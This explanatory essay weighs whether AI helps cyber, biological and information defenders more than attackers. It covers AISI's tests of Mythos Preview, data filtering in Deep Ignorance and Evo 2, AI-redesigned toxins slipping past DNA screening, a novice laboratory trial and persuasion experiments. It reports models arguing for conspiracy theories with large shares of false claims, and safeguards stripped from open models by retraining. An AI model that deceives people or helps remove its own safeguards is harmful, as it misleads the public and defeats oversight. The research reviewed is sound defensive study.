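Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated ones. AISI's simulations had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. It plans to run simulations with active monitoring and a live response. Those would also let it test how well AI can notice intruders and shut them out, which none of the repair benchmarks measures.

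Repair benchmarks also leave out installation, which was the slow step in Lohn and Jackson's model. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that in large organisations a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. During that delay, the patch itself may help attackers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox security patches into working exploits. Anthropic estimated that the model's exploits for Windows cost about $2,000 each.

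Correlations can't show whether training a model in one skill improves the other. Repair and attack scores could rise together because better reasoning improves both, even if practising repair does nothing for attack. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on flaws and their correct repairs, training another copy on an equal amount of ordinary programming, and comparing how well the two exploit flaws. If the copy trained on repair became the better attacker, the defensive training would have caused offensive spillover. If both improved equally, the cause would be programming practice in general, and a developer could add the defensive training without making the model more dangerous than an ordinary coding model.

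## Experiments in removing dangerous abilities from models

Developers can test whether a model's other skills depend on a dangerous one by leaving out the training material that teaches it and checking which others get worse. Most of these experiments concern biology, where the dangerous texts are a fairly small and recognisable part of all writing, while the material that helps a model break into software is scattered through ordinary code.

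### Language models that never read the dangerous texts

A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to recover it with more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it works better to keep the model from learning the material at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using the full collection of text for some models and a filtered version for others.

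The filter worked in three steps:

1. An existing AI model drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to matter, and the program kept them.
3. A small classifier, which had learned partly from examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to discard.

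The two filtering stages together used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was more than 8% of the total.

The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on facts that are harmless in themselves but that people with dangerous knowledge tend to know. Someone can score 46% on the exam by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. An exam can't show whether a model would help someone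 in a laboratory, so testing that requires trials with people.

Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because both overlap heavily with the material they had filtered. The result therefore shows that a developer can remove dangerous biology from a model without harming its knowledge of history or physics, but a scientist designing a vaccine might still miss much of what the filter removed.

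The filtered models also substantially resisted deliberate retraining on the kind of text the researchers had removed, even after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within several hundred steps. Retraining on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not restore the removed knowledge, which is useful because companies often adapt open models to their own documents.

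However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can retrain a model could train it for longer at little extra cost. They expect such a person to run short of good training material before computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous information would probably be harder to assemble.

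Filtered models can also use information in their prompts, and they answered well when given a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that a person who has already found the passage needs the model less. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a library of dual-use biology for vetted scientists only, so the same model could serve both the public and vaccine designers. This would make data filtering much more useful for biodefence, but somebody would have to choose the scientists, and filtering appealed to supporters of d/acc partly because it needs no such gatekeeper.

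The experiment does not show what would happen in a much larger model. These models were not trained as chatbots. They were also weaker than other open models of their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer about half of the original exam. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of science. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. When other researchers removed toxic language from training text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

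### A genome model without human viruses

The Arc Institute ran a similar experiment with Evo 2, a genome model that biologists use. Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data but kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria.

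Removing dangerous abilities left much of the useful ability intact. Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, describes how the developers used the model to design new versions of a small bacteriophage with 11 genes. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. This could eventually help to treat infections that resist antibiotics. Another team used Evo 2 to estimate how variants of a human gene affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease. But when the developers tried to get dangerous output, the model's results for proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random".

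Nielsen had predicted that further training would quickly and easily undo the exclusion. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) have since tested the exclusion. Both found that it was incomplete and that outsiders could partly reverse it. Black and Hanke's team was not fully independent, because two of its members had also helped write the Evo 2 paper.

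The abilities they recovered were weak. On one prediction task, Black and colleagues measured a score of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Wei and colleagues described the model's abilities as limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". Both teams used the version with 7 billion parameters, not the largest, which has 40 billion, and neither tested whether the model could design a working virus. So Nielsen was right that the exclusion is not secure, but these results don't show that getting around it produces a dangerous tool.

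The exclusion from Evo 2 looks less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two experiments measured different things. One plausible reason is that a language model can't easily guess a fact it has never read, while a genome model learns general patterns in how genes and proteins work. Viruses depend on their hosts' cells, so the model may still learn something about them from non-viral genomes. If so, a more capable genome model would infer more of the missing information, and developers would have to retest the exclusion with each new version.

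Black and colleagues also warn that limiting what a model learns about viruses may slow vaccine design, particularly in an epidemic, when speed matters most. That could make Buterin's target of a vaccine within a month harder to meet. But defenders might not need the general model for every step. On the task where the altered Evo 2 scored 0.59, a tool built only for that task scored 0.8.

### Narrow tools against frontier models

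A narrow AI tool can be dangerous even if it does little to advance general AI. In the best-known warning, from 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to discover drugs, showed that a model they had built to predict toxicity and help chemists avoid harmful molecules could be used to find such molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, nobody made or tested any of the molecules the model proposed, and the researchers withheld the operational details. The case therefore shows how easily someone could redirect the tool, but provides little evidence of how toxic the molecules were.

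Filtering would not have solved this problem, because removing the model's knowledge of toxicity would also have made it useless for its intended purpose. On the scale of reliance, the model was a level 2 tool, with almost no spillover into general AI but serious potential for offensive use. Controlling who could use it was about the only way to separate its intended use from its offensive use.

In cyberdefence, the dispute is about whether defenders need frontier models at all. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it said it wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. A few days later, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort of the security firm AISLE, argued that small, cheap models could already do much of the same analysis. AISLE's own system finds and repairs flaws using models from several developers, so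 the firm benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model, while Anthropic benefits if they believe the opposite.

Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the code that contained each one, and gave it to small models with some context. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder, and only one model explained it fully.

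After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when he gave it the repaired code. AISLE then ran six models three times on both the flawed and the repaired code. The table combines those results with AISLE's own grades for the OpenBSD analysis.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on the repaired code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
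|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | F |

The models raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b got every run right, but in another test, it and several much more expensive models failed to identify code written to resemble a common database flaw as safe.

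False alarms matter more in a whole program than in a single function. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain flaws. A model that finds all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the safe functions produces 6,660 false alarms, so only one alert in 667 is real. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, there are about 100 false alarms, which a small team could check. The true rate on ordinary code is probably well below two-thirds, because repaired code looks very much like the flawed original and AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. Still, Fort had done a large part of the search for the models by choosing the right function in advance. He acknowledges that these were not searches of whole programs and argues that the system around the model should narrow the search and filter out false alarms.

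The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that a second study had also reproduced much of Anthropic's showcase with small open models. In reply, the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes an experiment by Semgrep, which sells code scanners and so has its own commercial interest. Semgrep gave open models and frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a set of tools and the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, then asked them to find vulnerabilities without saying where in the file to look. In the discussion of the post, a critic of AISLE said that even the frontier models had failed, and that AISLE's own follow-up had recovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw.

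These findings are compatible if the models are doing different tasks. Small models can often recognise a flaw once something else has led them to it, while Mythos Preview seems much better at searching for flaws without help. Building an attack is a third task, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* stresses. AISI, which has no product to sell, also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier frontier models, but its tests measured attack skill.

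AISLE's record with real software is better evidence than its tests on isolated code. The firm reports finding more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But Fort says that AISLE used a range of models for this work, including Anthropic's. The record therefore shows that defenders could find many flaws before Mythos Preview existed, but not that small models are enough.

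If AISLE is even partly right, a hospital or a volunteer developer can get useful protection without paying for the next frontier model, which weakens the case for advancing the frontier for the sake of defence. This would not show that defence can be separated from attack, because criminals can download the same small models and can tolerate false alarms if they need only one working flaw. The restrictions on Mythos Preview would also give defenders less time than Anthropic hoped, at least for the kinds of flaw that small models can find.

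### The gap in DNA screening

Defenders sometimes have to demonstrate a weakness before anyone can repair it. DNA companies check orders with software that compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones. This worked reasonably well when dangerous proteins came from nature, but AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar.

In 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues found that AI-redesigned versions of a known toxin mostly passed screening at four companies (The Tech, 2025). At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council held up their paper and told Horvitz he probably didn't want to distribute it.

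Before publishing, the researchers worked with DNA manufacturers, screening software developers and biosecurity specialists to run a larger test and fix the software. The enlarged team posted a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. *Science* published the journal article, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The researchers had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the screening tools did not reliably catch them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the developers quickly wrote a fix, though a small fraction of the variants still gets through. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have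 worked.

Other scientists need the variants and the code to check the study and improve the screening, but the same material would help somebody who wanted to avoid it. The researchers gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent non-profit, which releases it in three tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the software itself. IBBIS checks who is asking and what they want to do, and approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can relax the restrictions if the material becomes less dangerous.

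The exercise separated a defensive product from the dangerous research behind it. Every DNA company can use the improved screening, which can't make a toxin, but only vetted people can see the hazardous variants. It was also important to improve the screening before publishing, because a paper in 2023 would have alerted attackers to the gap while it was still open. The drawbacks are that most scientists have to trust the results without checking them, and that the arrangement relies on IBBIS's good judgment.

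The repair may not last. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time, and recommends using AI to judge sequences by their likely function. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre similarly thought the hard task ahead would be predicting which proteins that don't yet exist might be dangerous. But like the toxicity predictor, a model that did this well could also help someone looking for a dangerous protein, so its owners would have to guard it more carefully than a list.

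Another option is to act before anyone orders DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes a very early-stage tool that checks requests to protein-design programs for potentially harmful targets. The organisation thinks the tool may work better combined with special access for trusted users, which OpenAI already offers for its biology model GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic offers for Claude Science.

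### Biodefences that need little AI

Air filters avoid these difficulties, because they trap particles in the same way whether the particles carry measles or an engineered virus. If the air in a room is well mixed, the concentration of infectious particles settles at:

concentration = particles released per hour / (room volume × air changes per hour)

Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour. Adding a portable filter that cleans four roomfuls an hour raises the total to six, so the concentration of airborne germs falls to a third. To reach Buterin's estimate of a fourfold reduction in spread, the school would need six extra air changes an hour, assuming that infections fall in proportion to the concentration. Filters cost money, make noise and need maintenance, and they help less when people stand face to face. Solving these problems doesn't require a better AI model.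 The same is true of well-fitting masks and ultraviolet lamps that inactivate airborne germs.

Wastewater monitoring needs more computing but hardly any frontier AI. Laboratories regularly run standard tests on sewage for known pathogens. They can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for sequences that are becoming more common. A sequence that turns up 3 times in one week, then 6, 12 and 24 times over the next three weeks, deserves attention even if nobody knows what it does. Ordinary statistics can detect that pattern, and knowing how to detect it doesn't help anyone make a virus.

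AI is more useful when public health officials need to know what an unfamiliar sequence does. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2 to look for genetic features of concern in samples that contain DNA from many organisms. The researchers have kept their code and data private because of the risk of misuse, and they review each request for access. A health department that only wants an early warning can avoid that risk by counting sequences instead.

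## Trials with people in biology and persuasion

To find out whether AI helps people do dangerous work, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare what the two groups achieve. Randomised trials, which assign people to the groups by chance, provide the best evidence. In biology, the largest laboratory trial of this kind tested skills an attacker would need. In persuasion, researchers have used the same models to mislead people and to correct them.

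### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

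The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measure RNA. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three middle tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

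Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

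Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, though they estimated a probability of about 85% that it helped. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had preregistered.

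The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core sequence.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at producing viruses within eight weeks, even though such models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. High test scores are therefore weak evidence of practical help. But newer models could help novices more, because some of the obstacles were faults that developers can fix. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues say that newer tools specialised in biology make far fewer such errors. Other obstacles, such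 as learning manual techniques, may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because people learn these techniques more easily by watching them.

The participants may not have got the most out of the models either, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, so it doesn't determine what biological risk level a developer should assign to a 2026 model.

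The trial also can't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because it had no matching group of defenders. The task closest to defensive work was measuring RNA, which diagnostic laboratories also do, and AI made no significant difference there. A direct comparison would need trials in which hospital and public-health staff used the same models to diagnose infections, detect outbreaks or design vaccines.

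Hong and colleagues offer one reason to expect AI to benefit defenders sooner than amateur attackers. Trained scientists can notice when a model is wrong and work out what to ask next, whereas novices may not. Other studies have reported that AI sped up trained scientists' work. Most people who design vaccines are trained, but so was the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, and AI would also help an attacker like him.

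### Wei Dai's asymmetry

In his reply to Buterin's first essay in 2023, Wei Dai repeated an objection about persuasion that he had made some years before. He argued that manipulating someone is easy to optimise, because an AI can try many approaches and check whether the target now believes or does what the manipulator wants. Protecting that person is much harder to optimise, because nobody has a clear test that separates manipulation from useful information. Isolating the person would block the manipulation, but it would also stop them learning from others.

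If he is right, better AI helps attackers more than defenders in info-defence, even if both sides use the same model. When he made a similar argument earlier, another researcher answered that people can reason deliberately and should often be able to tell when something is misleading them. Experiments can partly test both claims.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiments supporting defence. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had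 not covered also fell.

In June 2026 the Chinese news portal Sina reported, in *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变*, that *Science* had attached an expression of concern to the paper after the researchers themselves found errors in their data. They released a correction that September, and the updated record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gives 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. The reduction in belief was still about 20% and still persisted after two months.

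Accuracy seemed to be part of the method's appeal. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, published before the correction, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's checked claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

Old conspiracy theories are an easy case, because people have had decades to collect the evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 participants) and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 participants). In both experiments, the conversations lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points more on a 100-point scale than an unrelated chat did. They also lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did. When almost nothing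 was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied less on evidence and more often urged people to wait for it.

The later effects were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people in the debunking group had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After Kirk's death, the researchers asked participants about a later shooting at a church in Michigan, and the debunking conversations had no detectable effect on their beliefs about it. General belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower in the debunking group.

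The method also appears to work on a politically charged belief. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who thought fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. The participants' confidence in this belief fell, most among those who had been surest. Tailoring the arguments to each person's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

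These trials show that AI can help correct false beliefs, but they don't test the hardest part of Wei Dai's problem. The researchers decided in advance which beliefs the AI should argue against and measured success by whether people gave them up, so the defender's goal was as simple as the manipulator's. An AI that protects someone in daily life would first have to work out which of a hundred messages are misleading.

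### The same method in reverse

If debunking works because the AI can optimise for changing beliefs, the same AI should also be able to spread false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. They chose unsure participants to make the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

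The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The last column gives the share of the AI's claims that an automated fact-checker rated as false when the AI was promoting the theory. The three newer models in the last rows had explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
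| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. This supports symmetry between attack and defence. Participants also rated the safeguard-free GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory, which counts against the idea that people's own reasoning protects them. Trust in AI rose more among these participants than among those who heard it debunk the theory.

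Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims cut the promotional effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In some conversations, the AI began collecting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which would be hard for fact-checkers to catch because each sentence is correct.

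A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, seemed to have a similar constraint built in. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused in another 15.6%, and average belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can give truth an advantage, but whether it lasts depends on who controls the model. The researchers' first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed with extra training, and a propagandist could do the same to an open-weight model. Relying on a company to decide which claims its model may argue for is also hard to reconcile with d/acc's distrust of central authorities.

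The experiments found a few advantages for truth that don't depend on the developer:

- Debunking produced more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.
- Corrections worked. After the safeguard-free GPT-4o had promoted a theory, another conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.
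- People were more careful about what they would share. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini or Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

The difference in sharing could matter a lot, because a false belief that people keep to themselves spreads slowly. But participants only wrote mock posts and said how likely they would be to share them, because the researchers couldn't ethically encourage people to publish conspiracy theories.

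For the same reason, before the experiment ended they corrected everyone they had misled. That was right, but it meant nobody could measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted, as the 2024 debunking experiments did for corrected beliefs with their two-month follow-up. The corrections also came immediately, from an AI with exact information about which claims were false. Outside a study, most people would hear the correction late or not at all.

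### Why AI persuades

An AI's persuasiveness seems to depend more on how much information it supplies than on how well it knows its audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both methods had more effect than personalising the arguments or using larger models. They worked by getting the AI to supply more information, and where they made it more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

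This affects the case for frontier development. If persuasion depends mainly on extra training and prompting, a group spreading falsehoods doesn't need the strongest model, so restricting that model would give only limited protection. Defenders may not need it either. A fact-checking charity could probably gain more by adapting an existing model than by waiting for the next one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. On ten British policy questions, AI moved attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the questions and spent about eight hours on paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

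The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how it had been prompted and read what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

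The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied. This is the strongest evidence for Wei Dai's side, because an attacker who ignores accuracy can make claims faster and loses little by doing so.

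This result also means that human fact-checkers would struggle to win an argument against a fast AI, which supports the claim that defenders need AI. But the experiment suggests a defence that requires no AI. A messaging service could limit the length and speed of messages from accounts a user doesn't know. This would remove the AI's speed advantage within each conversation, although a propagandist could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

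AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a canvasser.

### How much of this lasts outside a study

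The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

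A single conversation may therefore do little lasting damage, but most real campaigns would use more than one. People talk to chatbots every day, and these trials can't show whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or teach people to resist it. They also can't show what happens when a person hears from both a manipulator and a defender in the same week.

The participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them for their attention. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is more of a stranger's time than a propagandist can usually count on. Debunkers face a further problem, because people who distrust official accounts may never choose to talk to a fact-checking AI. But a chatbot that someone already trusts could have much more influence than an unfamiliar one in a study. Wei Dai was also worried about AI changing people's values, perhaps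 over years, and a short conversation about a tax or a conspiracy theory can't test that.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, the correction system on X that Buterin praised, tests AI's defensive use outside the laboratory. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. To pick out the notes that appeal to both sides, the system predicts each rating, in simplified form, like this:

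predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates all these values from past ratings and uses the note's helpfulness to decide whether to publish it. In an invented example, 80% of raters are on the left and 20% on the right. One note averages 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right, while another averages 0.7 from both. The partisan note has the higher simple average, 0.74 to 0.70. But the formula attributes most of that note's support to its slant, so the note that both sides like gets the higher helpfulness score.

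This partly answers Wei Dai, because defenders can measure whether people who usually disagree agree that a correction is useful. If those people do agree, defenders don't need a general test for manipulation.

In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters judged 13.07% of an AI writer's notes helpful and 1.12% unhelpful, compared with 18.02% and 4.13% of notes by people. When raters reached a verdict, it was therefore favourable for about 92% of the AI's notes and 81% of the human notes. The AI also had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI because its notes were submitted later and collected fewer ratings, which the system penalises.

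AI writers have since supported an 86% increase in helpful notes shown widely on X, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Most of the successful AI notes were on posts where no human had proposed a note, so the AI mainly added corrections that would otherwise have been missing. People still did well on fast-changing subjects and those that needed more awareness of context.

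These figures measure raters' approval, not how many readers changed their minds or whether the notes were correct. The supply of volunteer raters also limits how far the system can grow, however many notes AI can write. The 2025 proposal to train the AI writers on people's ratings adds another risk. If raters are as bad at spotting false claims as the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, the AI could learn to write false notes that both sides like. X could check for this by regularly giving independent fact-checkers a random sample of approved notes.

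## Engineering results in software proofs and hardware checks

A proof checker is much harder to fool than the people who rate an AI's fact-checks, who can be persuaded by a smooth falsehood. It is a simple program that checks each step of a mathematical proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Formal verification uses such programs to check proofs about how software behaves. Formal verification is probably d/acc's best candidate for a defence that attackers can't use equally well, because a finished proof protects whoever runs the program and doesn't help anyone break into it.

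### A proof about withdrawals

Suppose a bank wants software that never lets a withdrawal exceed the balance. The work has four steps:

1. Specification. Someone writes the requirement as mathematics: for every balance b of zero or more and every request w, the amount paid is at most b.
2. Code. A programmer or an AI writes the program: if w is at most b, pay w and reduce the balance by w; otherwise pay nothing.
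3. Proof. There are two cases. If w is at most b, the program pays w, which is at most b. If w is more than b, it pays 0, which is also at most b.
4. Checking. The checker confirms that each step follows and that the two cases cover every possible request.

The proof covers all balances and requests, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. This matters most for flaws that appear only with unusual numbers. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) gives an example from cryptography, where a calculation looks right for small test values but gives wrong results without warning near a large prime number. The proof for this calculation fails unless the prime is above 65,792, so nobody can accidentally release the program with a smaller one.

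A proof checker lets people use a proof written by AI without trusting the AI, but the checker could contain a mistake, so its developers keep it small. Lean (2026), a programming language and tool for writing proofs, has several independent checkers, and a disagreement between them can expose an error that a single checker might miss.

People also have to trust the specification, and the bank's is too weak. If a customer asks to withdraw −£100, the request is below the balance, so the program "pays" −£100 and the balance rises by £100, yet the proof is still correct. A program that never pays anyone would also meet the specification. Somebody has to think of adding that requests must be positive and that the program must pay valid ones. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described to The Peterman Post a future in which people write down precisely what they want and AI produces both the code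 and the proof. People would then mainly have to get the specification right.

### Buterin's secure core

In May 2026, Buterin set out his hopes for this method in *A shallow dive into formal verification*. He has a practical interest in it because thieves who find a flaw in an Ethereum program that holds money can often take it permanently.

Buterin was replying to people who think AI has made secure code impossible. Some say that a defender must spend more on AI than the attacker, and others want developers to stop publishing their source code. If they are right, only large organisations will be able to protect themselves, which would be a serious defeat for d/acc. Buterin accepts that AI bug-finding is a severe problem but expects it to be temporary. Safer programming languages, better testing and sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, have been reducing flaws for decades,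 and he thinks AI-written proofs will speed this up. His argument is strongest for flaws that a proof can rule out. A defender who has proved that a program contains no memory errors doesn't need to search for them before an attacker does.

He thinks software will divide into a small secure core, which people verify very carefully, and a large outer part that AI may write quickly and badly. The core would include at least part of the operating system, and each outer program would run in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible. An attacker who took over a badly written photo app then couldn't reach the owner's bank details. This design protects less when the outer program needs sensitive data to do its job. A hospital's records system must read the records, so a flaw in it can expose them even if the core works perfectly.

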